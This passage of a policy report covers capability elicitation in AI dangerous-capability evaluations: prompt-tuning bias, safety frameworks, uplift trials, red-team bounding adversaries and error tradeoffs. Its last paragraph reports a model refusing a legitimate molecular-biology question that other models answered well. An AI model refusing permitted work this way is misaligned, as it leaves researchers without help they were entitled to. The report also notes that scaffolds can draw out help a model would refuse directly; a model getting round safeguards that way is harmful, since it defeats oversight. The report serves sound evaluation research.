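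In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 tuning runs raised scores by an average of 7.9 points on the tasks used for tuning and 5.2 points on new tasks from the same benchmark, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. But *Bad Genius* (2026) warns that a program searching for better scaffolds can find shortcuts that work across a whole benchmark, and testing on held-out tasks from that benchmark would not reveal them. It proposes also testing the scaffold on altered versions of the same tasks, which takes less work than designing new ones.

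Reading the tuned prompts can also help. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) compared programs for improving an agent on difficult command-line tasks. One program, GEPA, expanded a 5-line prompt to 103 lines, much of it lessons about particular tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 62.5% to 70.8% on those tasks, but on a larger set that included new ones it was 54.5%, compared with 56.8% for the original agent. Another program, Meta-Harness, made general repairs instead, such as handling badly formed commands, and its agent reached 68.2% on the larger set. The percentages suggest that this set had only 22 tasks with two attempts each, so GEPA's shortfall would be a single attempt. All three researchers work for a company whose own program came first, so the ranking is less convincing than the contrast between the two kinds of change.

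Gains from automatic tuning sometimes carry over to quite different tests. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), improved scaffolds also worked on new kinds of classification data and, in mathematics, with models not used in the search. *MemoHarness* (2026) tested learned scaffolds on six outside task sets and found some gains.

### Which error is worse?

Choosing the best of 20 prompts on 100 tasks inflates the score by about 5 points, far less than the 29-point gap Pimpale and colleagues found between two scaffolds. Even if some of that gap came from building knowledge of the benchmark into the better scaffold, too little elicitation can clearly cause the larger error. The selection error is also easier to estimate than the elicitation gap, because a team can calculate it or test the chosen prompt on new tasks.

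A score that is too high may lead a developer to delay a release or add unnecessary safeguards, which is usually less serious than releasing a dangerous model with too little protection because its score was too low. A safety team may therefore reasonably accept some upward bias, although false alarms could eventually make developers take the evaluations less seriously. The case for accepting this bias is weaker when the goal is to measure progress, because errors in either direction distort the trend.

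Tuning can also make a score too low. In one of Giummarra and colleagues' experiments, an edit that raised the score on the selection tasks by 0.8 points lowered it by 6.2 points on new ones. If the development score is far above the test score, METR suggests also testing a version of the agent less closely fitted to the development tasks. Taking the higher of the two test scores is also a form of selection, but it adds only about 1.4 points with 100 tasks and a correlation of 0.75.

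METR's rule on repairing spurious failures also covers the final test, so evaluators who use a separate test set don't have to record trivial failures. They can fix the problem and run the task again, continue from the point of failure, or count the run as a success. The rules for removing successes are stricter. METR recommends changing and rerunning a task that seems too easy only if there is a clear bug or a new human trial shows that the task has become easier.

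These repairs can themselves bias the score upward, because rerunning a failed task gives the model another chance. Suppose evaluators repair and rerun 10 failures out of 100 tasks, and the model would pass half of those on a second attempt anyway. The score would rise by 5 percentage points even if the repairs did nothing. Evaluators can check for this bias by rerunning some failed tasks without the repair, or avoid it by rerunning every task with the repair.

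## What do safety frameworks require of the people doing the prompting?

Several AI developers and the European Union's code of practice have adopted the standard that evaluators should elicit as much from a model as the people likely to misuse it could. This standard doesn't specify how many hours or attempts are enough. Anthropic's policy used fixed numbers in 2023, switched to matching likely attackers in 2024, and now has no specific standard for elicitation. In November 2026, the company announced that it had met one of its thresholds based on expected progress, not the score of any current model.

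### Anthropic's rules from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in its current version on 8 July and includes a log of earlier changes. These are the main rules that affect elicitation:

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effort | Use 1% of compute for elicitation | Match the expected efforts of potential adversaries | Put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk |
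| Safety margin | Sixfold in effective compute | Show that the model is "sufficiently far" from the threshold, and estimate informally what later progress will add | No fixed margin |
| Next assessment | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or three months of post-training improvements | After a fourfold rise or six months of post-training improvements | A risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis of any significantly more capable model |

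Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

The 2023 margin meant that a model that passed its tests should have stayed below the threshold until effective compute had risen sixfold. The next tests were due after a fourfold rise, which left only a factor of 1.5 for errors and for better elicitation in the meantime. A new scaffold worth a doubling of compute would have brought the total rise to eightfold, exceeding the sixfold margin. AISI cites elicitation techniques worth factors of five to twenty, although a good test would already include many of them.

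In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its evaluations in one domain weren't designed to show a sixfold margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead. To do better, it would have needed to know how test scores rise with compute, including on tasks that current models fail.

The same review describes how frequent testing can conflict with careful testing. Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline and used the delay to improve its elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Some of its evaluations also lacked basic techniques, such as generating several answers and keeping the best, or prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much ability, and it began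 tracking such gaps. But both techniques were widely known, so a test without them would probably not have met the 2024 standard of matching an adversary's efforts.

That standard is better targeted than the 1% rule, because a team can spend a lot of compute on a poor method. But it requires evaluators to guess who the adversaries are and how hard they will work, and a team short of time may underestimate them.

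In 2024 and 2025, the decision rule also depended on how far a model was from the capability thresholds. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with its existing safeguards if the model was far enough from them. If the model had passed one, Anthropic had to strengthen the safeguards and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model didn't need even stronger ones.

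GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy tied each level of capability to required protections, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says in it that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The company's risk reports must include the evaluations of each model they cover and the results, but need not include the hours, attempts or computing that went into elicitation.

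The 2026 rules also dropped an explicit requirement to reassess models after elicitation improves. Under the 2024 policy, six months of improvements to prompts, tools and fine-tuning required a new assessment, even if nobody had trained a larger model. Now a separate analysis is due when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A much better scaffold for a model already on sale wouldn't clearly require one. The next regular risk report would cover that model, but Anthropic doesn't promise to repeat the elicitation.

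### Users named in the thresholds

Anthropic's current policy has no elicitation standard, but its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons describe particular users. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known kinds of weapon. The higher threshold covers novel weapons and a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model reaches it if it would let such a team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

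This suggests that weeks of professional prompt tuning are a realistic part of the test for the higher threshold. For the lower one, the evaluator also has to consider whether people with an undergraduate degree could find the same prompts or get them from someone else.

In Anthropic's comparison, "otherwise" means with access only to the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline keeps a series of small gains from going unnoticed. If evaluators compared each new model only with the one before, ten models could each add a little help without any of them looking like a large step.

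Anthropic sets a much more concrete standard for people who look for jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. At its threshold for automated research, it plans to have internal testers who are better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants combined in its bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic can check this by comparing what the two groups find. For capability elicitation, METR suggests having a second team try to beat the first. That would allow a similar comparison, but Anthropic's policy doesn't require one.

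### What a safety margin has to cover

METR's 2024 guidance proposes a margin for improvements that people make to a model after it is tested. The size of that margin should depend on what those people can change. Most users can change only prompts and tools, but someone who steals a model can also train it further. In METR's study from the same year, OpenAI's post-training had added about three times as many points as METR's later work on the agent. A thief would have less left to gain from training than OpenAI did, because the stolen model would already have been post-trained.

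The margin also depends on the time until the next test. Suppose, as an invented example, that a threshold corresponds to a score of 70% and a model scores 55%. The evaluators think the best techniques available today would add 5 points and new techniques will add 1 point a month. If the next test is six months away, the margin has to be 5 + 6 = 11 points. The model could then reach 66%, which is still below the threshold. If the next test is a year away, the model could reach 72%, which is above the threshold.

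This makes it possible to judge a change like Anthropic's, from three months to six. In the example, the longer interval adds 3 points to the margin. If the extra time lets evaluators reduce the elicitation gap from 5 points to 1, the total margin still falls, from 8 points to 7. If they reduce the gap only to 4, the total margin rises to 10.

Evaluators could estimate the monthly gain by tuning prompts for an old model with the newest techniques. Reusing the new model's prompts would probably give too low a figure, because they may not suit the old model.

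A margin in percentage points applies only to the test on which it was estimated. Pimpale and colleagues found a 29-point gap between two scaffolds on software problems, but an evaluator can't infer much from that about how many points to allow on a biology test. A margin in effective compute avoids this problem but requires a forecast that Anthropic couldn't make with confidence. Neither kind covers a sudden jump, such as when a new scaffold lets an agent finish tasks it had always failed.

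### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European code

OpenAI sets its capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI aimed to test models with the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses, to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model. It also treated the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability.

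In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting this framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. That month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

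OpenAI's description of that threshold makes elicitation part of the capability. A model meets it if, "with the right tools and access", it can find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without needing step-by-step human direction. A low score in a plain scaffold therefore wouldn't be enough to show that a model is below the threshold, because the evaluator might have given it the wrong tools. The condition about human direction excludes a model that needs an expert's guidance throughout. It's less clear whether it excludes a model that works alone after an expert has put all the guidance into the prompt.

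OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups the company's precautions by stage: containing models during research, testing and monitoring them in internal use, and protecting against misuse after release. OpenAI now reviews a model before it moves from one stage to the next. In September, OpenAI had gone further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI was still writing the framework for this.

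OpenAI has a second document for European and Californian law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the legal thresholds for training compute. One advantage of compute thresholds over test scores is that poor prompting can't make a model appear to fall below them. But they don't measure what the model can do, so they are more useful for deciding which models to test than which safeguards to use.

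Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had retesting rules much like Anthropic's. The company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version instead described an "alert threshold", a test result indicating that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next evaluation. The company also said it would try to give models suitable scaffolding during the tests. The alert threshold acts as a safety margin, and its size depends on the same forecasts.

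The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the safety and security chapter published in July 2025, signatories agree to use elicitation at least as good as the state of the art, and to match what people misusing the model could realistically achieve. Their safety margins have to allow for both under-elicitation and improvements after the assessment. They also have to report to the EU's AI Office on how they elicited the model, and generally update that report every six months for their most capable models. These terms cover more of the problem than Anthropic's current policy does, but to tell whether two models had received equal attention, a regulator would need a record of the effort spent on each as well as the description of methods.

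### A comparison of twelve companies

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is that elicitation efforts should match those of likely attackers. The researchers also argue that thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly.

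Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for analysing and evaluating risk was 17%, and a company that matched the best practice of any company on each of those criteria would still have scored only 39%. The equivalent figure for governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them, was 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, but that methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI are still being developed.

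The frameworks' largest gaps make an elicitation standard harder to apply. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Evaluators need those definitions to decide whether a model is far enough from a threshold. Many companies also left themselves discretion with phrases such as "as appropriate", and seven of the twelve gave no role to internal audit, which could check whether the elicitation was thorough.

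These grades measure companies' written commitments, not their practice. A company could score well even if it gave its evaluators only two days, while a careful evaluation team at a company with a vague framework would get no credit for its work. The scores also involve judgement, and they are already dated because Anthropic rewrote its policy two months after the study appeared.

The wording of these commitments has legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it's unclear what counts as a violation. A court could check whether a developer did the six weeks of elicitation it promised, but it would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise to make a "significant effort". The law may give companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

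### A threshold met by expectation

A developer meets Anthropic's threshold for automated research if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as double the normal rate. Neither condition depends on a score in the way that a threshold on a cybersecurity test might.

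Doubling here means making two ordinary years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9). The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research rather than from more staff or computing, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

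Anthropic therefore has to estimate how much of a gain came from each cause, much as evaluators do when they separate the model's contribution from that of the prompts. The policy doesn't list better elicitation among the other causes, although unequal elicitation effort on older and newer models could distort the measured rate.

Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define. It revised the wording in April and July 2026, the second time to make clear that a constant or slowing rate of progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

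On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its reason as "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

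Earlier measurements had come very close to the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. If that figure is just 1.5% too low, the true factor is 2, and the scaffold comparisons described earlier make it hard to believe that anyone can measure AI progress so precisely. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

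There is good reason to act on expectations, because by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research that caused it is already finished. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had noticed such an acceleration in the past only afterwards. A poor prompt also matters less when the decision is based on a forecast, since the decision doesn't wait for one model to reach a particular score.

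The disadvantage of a forecast is that outsiders can't easily check it. Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Its redactions also prevented METR from publishing forecasts of future models' performance. An outside evaluator who doubts a score can rerun the test with better prompts, but can't rerun a forecast without the data and assumptions behind it.

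Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold. It isn't clear how that applies when the company has met the threshold through its expected rate of progress but no current model has crossed it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company has already begun working with such evaluators. With that access, they could examine the forecasts as well as the models, and see how much work went into prompting each model.

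## Does it matter for a threshold whose prompting produced the score?

In the worked example, the new model scored 64 with its new prompts, and the other three combinations of model and prompts scored between 40 and 52. Suppose the threshold for stronger safeguards is 60, which only the new model with its new prompts reaches. The developer should add the safeguards if people likely to cause harm could write or obtain prompts that good, no matter who wrote the ones in the test. The source of the score matters more for deciding who those people are, how large a safety margin to keep, whether to retest released models, and what to expect from the next model.

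### The case for looking only at the total

A weapon does the same damage whether the model or the prompt supplied the crucial step. In the example, neither the new model nor the new prompts would pass 60 without the other, so the score of 64 can't be attributed to either alone. The Shapley values of 17 points for the model and 7 for the prompts divide the gain by convention, and dividing it doesn't reduce the risk.

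Attribution would also be easy to abuse. A developer could credit the new model with only its 17 points, put it at 40 + 17 = 57, and declare it below the threshold, although the system it tested had scored 64.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that evaluators should measure what a person and a model can do together. They define uplift as a ratio:

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

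People without the model still get a search engine and other ordinary tools. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third set of results, from the model working alone, to show whether people add anything to its output or merely pass it on.

This is a good argument against subtracting the prompts' share from a score. But the total still depends on who does the prompting. The new model scored 64 when prompted by a professional team that had six weeks, and 45 when prompted by novices who had one afternoon.

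### What ordinary users get out of a model

The gap between a model's score and its users' results can be large. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. They randomly assigned people to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

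Given the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

The transcripts show that correct answers were lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Second, about half of the models' correct suggestions were missing from people's final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. A better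 prompt might have prevented much of the first loss, but it would do less about the second, because a user who doesn't know medicine still has to decide which suggestion to believe.

These models were already old when the study came out, and the participants were reasoning about an imaginary illness. Results for biology are more mixed. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 and raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without models scored 22.2%.

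Even so, the novices with models often did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test they scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2% with only a plain prompt. A tuned prompt might have widened the gap. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. That result is less reliable because a few participants had found some of the questions online.

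Laboratory work is harder still. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All had the internet, and a randomly chosen half also had the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The main measure was whether participants completed three tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. Of the people with models, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

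With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect, since it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five of the trial's tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the steps of most tasks.

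Poor prompting may explain part of this. Two fifths of the people with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to check. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the transcripts and found that the models' frequent wrong advice was another cause. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 participants with model access as having requested the right materials. But many had requested several pieces, and their notebooks show that only 29 used the right ones with the right method. Since 12 participants succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high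 as 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that the mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models do. So an evaluator can't measure the gap between novices and experts on one model and apply the same discount to every later model. If a new model handles low-quality prompts better, novices gain more from the upgrade than a team whose prompts were already good.

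People between novice and expert may be the more pressing concern. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience mattered, but all their participants had very little.

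### How fast a good prompt spreads

A novice doesn't have to write a good prompt if somebody else publishes one. Anyone can use it as soon as it is online, and a company that builds it into a product can give it to every customer in a single update. Nobody seems to have measured how long prompts that help with dangerous tasks take to reach novices.

Skill at prompting probably spreads more slowly than published prompts do. Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using language models, including how to write prompts. The people in the model group then sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but still had trouble getting accurate answers on the DNA task. A published prompt would have saved them some of that trouble, but they would still have had to notice when an answer was wrong.

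How widely a prompt can be reused also depends on its content. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision point and asked what to do next. The best two agents met about 41% of the grading criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the relevant knowledge but hadn't applied it. Anyone can copy such a hint, but for a new research problem someone first has to know what the hint should be. For a known weapon, attackers all face much the same obstacles, so one specialist's hints could help all of them.

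In the worked example, the new prompts add 12 points to the new model's score. If those points come from general instructions, such as checking that each command has worked, novices could get most of the benefit once somebody publishes the instructions. If the points depend on a specialist who reads each answer and corrects the agent, novices would get much less. Evaluators can find out without any new tuning by giving the finished prompts to novices and seeing how far above 45 they score.

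Scaffolds can spread in the same way, and they may weaken safeguards as well as add ability. The biosecurity review cites evidence that a model can give help through a scaffold that it would refuse to give directly. Developers should therefore test their safeguards inside the scaffolds people use as well as on the bare model.

### Margins and retesting

Two models with the same score may need different margins, because further prompt tuning may raise one score more than the other. In the worked example, the new model scored 41 with plain prompts, 53 after one week of tuning and 58 after two. The first week added 12 points and the second added 5. If each further week added 5/12 as much as the one before, the score would pass the threshold of 60 in the third week and level off at nearly 62. If the team had stopped after two weeks and the developer had kept a 2-point margin, it would have been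 assuming that nobody else would spend another week tuning prompts.

If the scores had been 41, 57 and 58, the same calculation would put the plateau just above 58. That would be reasonable evidence that this team's methods couldn't reach 60.

Both calculations are unreliable. In the example, the team reached 64 after six weeks, so the first calculation was more than 2 points too low. With 100 tasks and a correlation of 0.75 between the errors in two weeks' scores, chance alone gives the difference between those scores a standard error of about 3.5 points. A steep curve is a good reason to widen the margin or keep tuning, but a slope estimated from two or three scores is too uncertain to determine exactly how much margin to add.

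Prompts that people find after an older model's release may also raise its score past the threshold. The split helps detect this because it involves running the new prompts on the old model. In the example, the old model scores 42 with the new prompts, which is well below the threshold. But if an older model had scored 57 at release and the new prompts added 4 points, it would now be past the threshold at 61, and its safeguards would date from when it seemed to be below it.

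The interaction between prompts and model shows which of these cases is more likely. If it is small, the new prompts improve the old model about as much as the new one, and probably help other models already in use. If it is large, the gain from the new prompts depends on the new model, so older models are less of a concern. Simply running the new prompts on the old model doesn't settle this, because they may not suit it.

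A developer's options after a bad result depend on who controls the model. A developer that runs the model only on its own servers can add safeguards the same day. Once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that define it), other people have copies that nobody can recall. A retest could still warn governments and laboratories, but the margin at release would have to cover every prompt, scaffold and round of further training that people might devise for as long as the copies remain useful.

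*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the laboratory trial, recommends repeating such trials regularly because AI and its users' skills both keep changing. Such trials are slow. Two new models came out during the eight-week trial in 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results the following February. Rerunning saved prompts on an automated test takes days, so it makes sense to do that often and reserve human trials for models whose automated scores have changed.

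### Forecasting the next model

A large interaction also affects forecasts. Suppose a second threshold is set at 70, and a developer wants to know if the next model will pass it. With the old prompts, the last upgrade added 12 points, from 40 to 52. Another 12 would put the next model at 64, below the threshold. With two weeks of tuning for each model, the last upgrade added 18 points, from 40 to 58, and another 18 would put the next model at 76, above the threshold.

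The forecast from fixed prompts is too low because it assumes that nobody will adapt the prompts to the next model. Extrapolating from the published scores of 40 and 64 gives 88, which is too high because it counts four extra weeks of tuning as progress. Scores from equal effort are a better basis, though a straight line through two models is a crude forecast with any of these scores. The interaction might not recur. A model that is the first to use some tool reliably may gain a lot from new prompts, while its successor, which also uses the tool reliably, gains little more.

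Forecasting what people will do with a model is harder than forecasting its test score. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression that predicts uplift from a new model's scores on public benchmarks, so that developers would need human trials only for spot checks or when the prediction passed a limit set in advance. But Bean and colleagues found almost no correlation between models' accuracy on medical exam questions and how well people did using the same models. When they replaced the human participants with users simulated by a language model, the simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results were only weakly related to those of real people.

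A biology trial produced a similar surprise. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it was unclear whether a novice could use that ability in a laboratory. Before seeing the trial's results, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would complete the main tasks with the internet alone and 27% with models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. A regression fitted to that trial might now underestimate how much models help, because newer models cope better with poor prompts.

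### Comparing two developers

Suppose developer A tunes its prompts for two weeks and reports a score of 58, while developer B tunes for six weeks and reports 62. With a threshold of 60, only B has to add safeguards, even though A's model may be more capable. If a threshold depends only on the score and doesn't require a minimum testing effort, developers can stay below it by testing less thoroughly. This is probably the strongest reason for regulators to ask how a developer obtained a score.

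Developers' tests differ in more than effort. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, point out that studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons also differ in whom they count as a non-expert, what they compare the model with, how they grade the results and what result they treat as decisive. They, most of whom worked at Amazon, propose setting all of these criteria before the study begins. In biology, for example, a participant would need to have passed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but not have finished a degree in the field.

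They tried the procedure with three groups, who wrote hypothetical plans. One group worked without the model, one used it from the start, and one wrote a plan without it and then used it to revise the plan. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. This design separates the model's help in writing a new plan from its help in improving an existing one. The specialists sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed a material benefit over public tools only for radiological weapons. A developer whose criterion was matching an expert's instructions would therefore have reached a more alarming conclusion than one whose criterion was a material benefit over public tools.

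The baselines also vary. Gupta and colleagues gave their comparison group a search engine. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the help novices got from a new model, Beam, with the help they got from Kimi K3, which was already available. The trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection describes it as small and not statistically significant. Anthropic's threshold uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. The same model could therefore add a lot compared with a search engine, somewhat less compared with the models of 2023, and nothing compared with Kimi K3. Each result would be correct, but a regulator can't put results with different baselines in one ranking.

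An outside evaluator that tests several developers' models can use the same tasks, baselines and staff for each, but it can put in the same effort only if each developer gives it the same amount of time. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gives the dates of one such test in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access to the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio sent its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November. An evaluator that had three months with a competitor's model would probably get closer to the limit of what that model can do.

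### Testing with a stand-in

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer proposes a way to set a threshold without working out how much of the score came from prompting. The developer would replace the people it is worried about with a "bounding adversary" that is at least as dangerous as they are. In practice this is a red team, a group that tries to get the most harmful performance it can out of the model. If the red team can't reach the threshold, weaker attackers shouldn't be able to either.

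So far in this report, a score has been a lower bound on what the model can do, while Clymer treats it as an upper bound. These are compatible because the upper bound applies only to some users. The model may be able to score higher than a red team's 55, but that result suggests that people with less skill and time than the red team won't get a higher score from it, at least for now.

The proposal replaces a hard question about causes with an easier one about labour and skill. In Clymer's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and each contractor would probably be more skilled. If outsiders publish a better scaffold, both the red team and lone attackers can use it.

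The comparison also has to account for time. A hundred contractors working for three weeks put in about 300 weeks of work, more than one person could do in five years. Four specialists put in only 12 weeks of work over the same period, and an attacker might well spend longer. The comparison is least favourable to the red team when thousands of people try independently, since the most successful of them may do much better than a typical red team member.

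A red team can't stand in for users when the users are the whole research community. Clymer acknowledges that a developer probably can't find a red team to match everyone who works on machine learning. After a release, those people may improve scaffolds and training methods enormously, so a test before release would have to account for work that nobody has done yet. Clymer says developers can either forecast the improvements and allow for them, or test under present conditions and repeat the test as methods advance. The second option requires keeping the model secure on the developer's servers, so developers must rely on the forecast if the weights are published or stolen.

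The bound can also be very loose. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, while people using them did so in about a third. A developer who worried only about novices but relied on the models' own scores would put heavy safeguards on models that novices can't misuse. Automated tests can also underestimate what people can do with a model. The novices who beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam show that a model with a plain prompt may do worse than the same model with a person helping it.

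### Missed crossings and false alarms

How loose a bound is acceptable depends on what the two possible errors cost. Let L be the loss if a developer misses a crossing, F the cost of a false alarm, and p the probability that the relevant users can pass the threshold. Stronger safeguards are worth having when pL is greater than (1 − p)F, or in other words when

p > F / (F + L)

If missing a crossing is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of a crossing, p, exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Suppose the estimate of what those users can reach has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. With a threshold of 60, the developer should add safeguards from a score of about 52. If a miss is only five times as bad, that score is about 55, and if the two errors are equally bad, it is 60. So people who agree about the evidence can disagree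 by 8 points about when to act. If the evaluators think they have under-elicited the model, they should act at an even lower score.

Vaccaro and colleagues think missing a threshold crossing is the worse error, so they want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They give a fivefold uplift as an example. They would also require evaluators who find no significant effect to show that the true effect lies below a limit chosen in advance. The laboratory trial rules out a fivefold average uplift, since its credible interval ends at 2.62. But Zhang and colleagues' novices, answering virology test questions on a screen, did 5.4 times as well with models as without them (27.7% against 5.1%), which would exceed a fivefold limit.

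Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst-case estimate, because better tools and more practised users could change it. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object to relying on attackers' inexperience because, in their view, the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

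False alarms mainly affect people doing legitimate work. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports how several models responded to a question about a method for removing human DNA from patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. According to the product in an earlier session, the model had stronger safeguards because it was more capable. All the other models answered, including four whose weights are public. An expert colleague of the researcher gave the highest mark, 85%, to two of those answers, one of which cost five cents.

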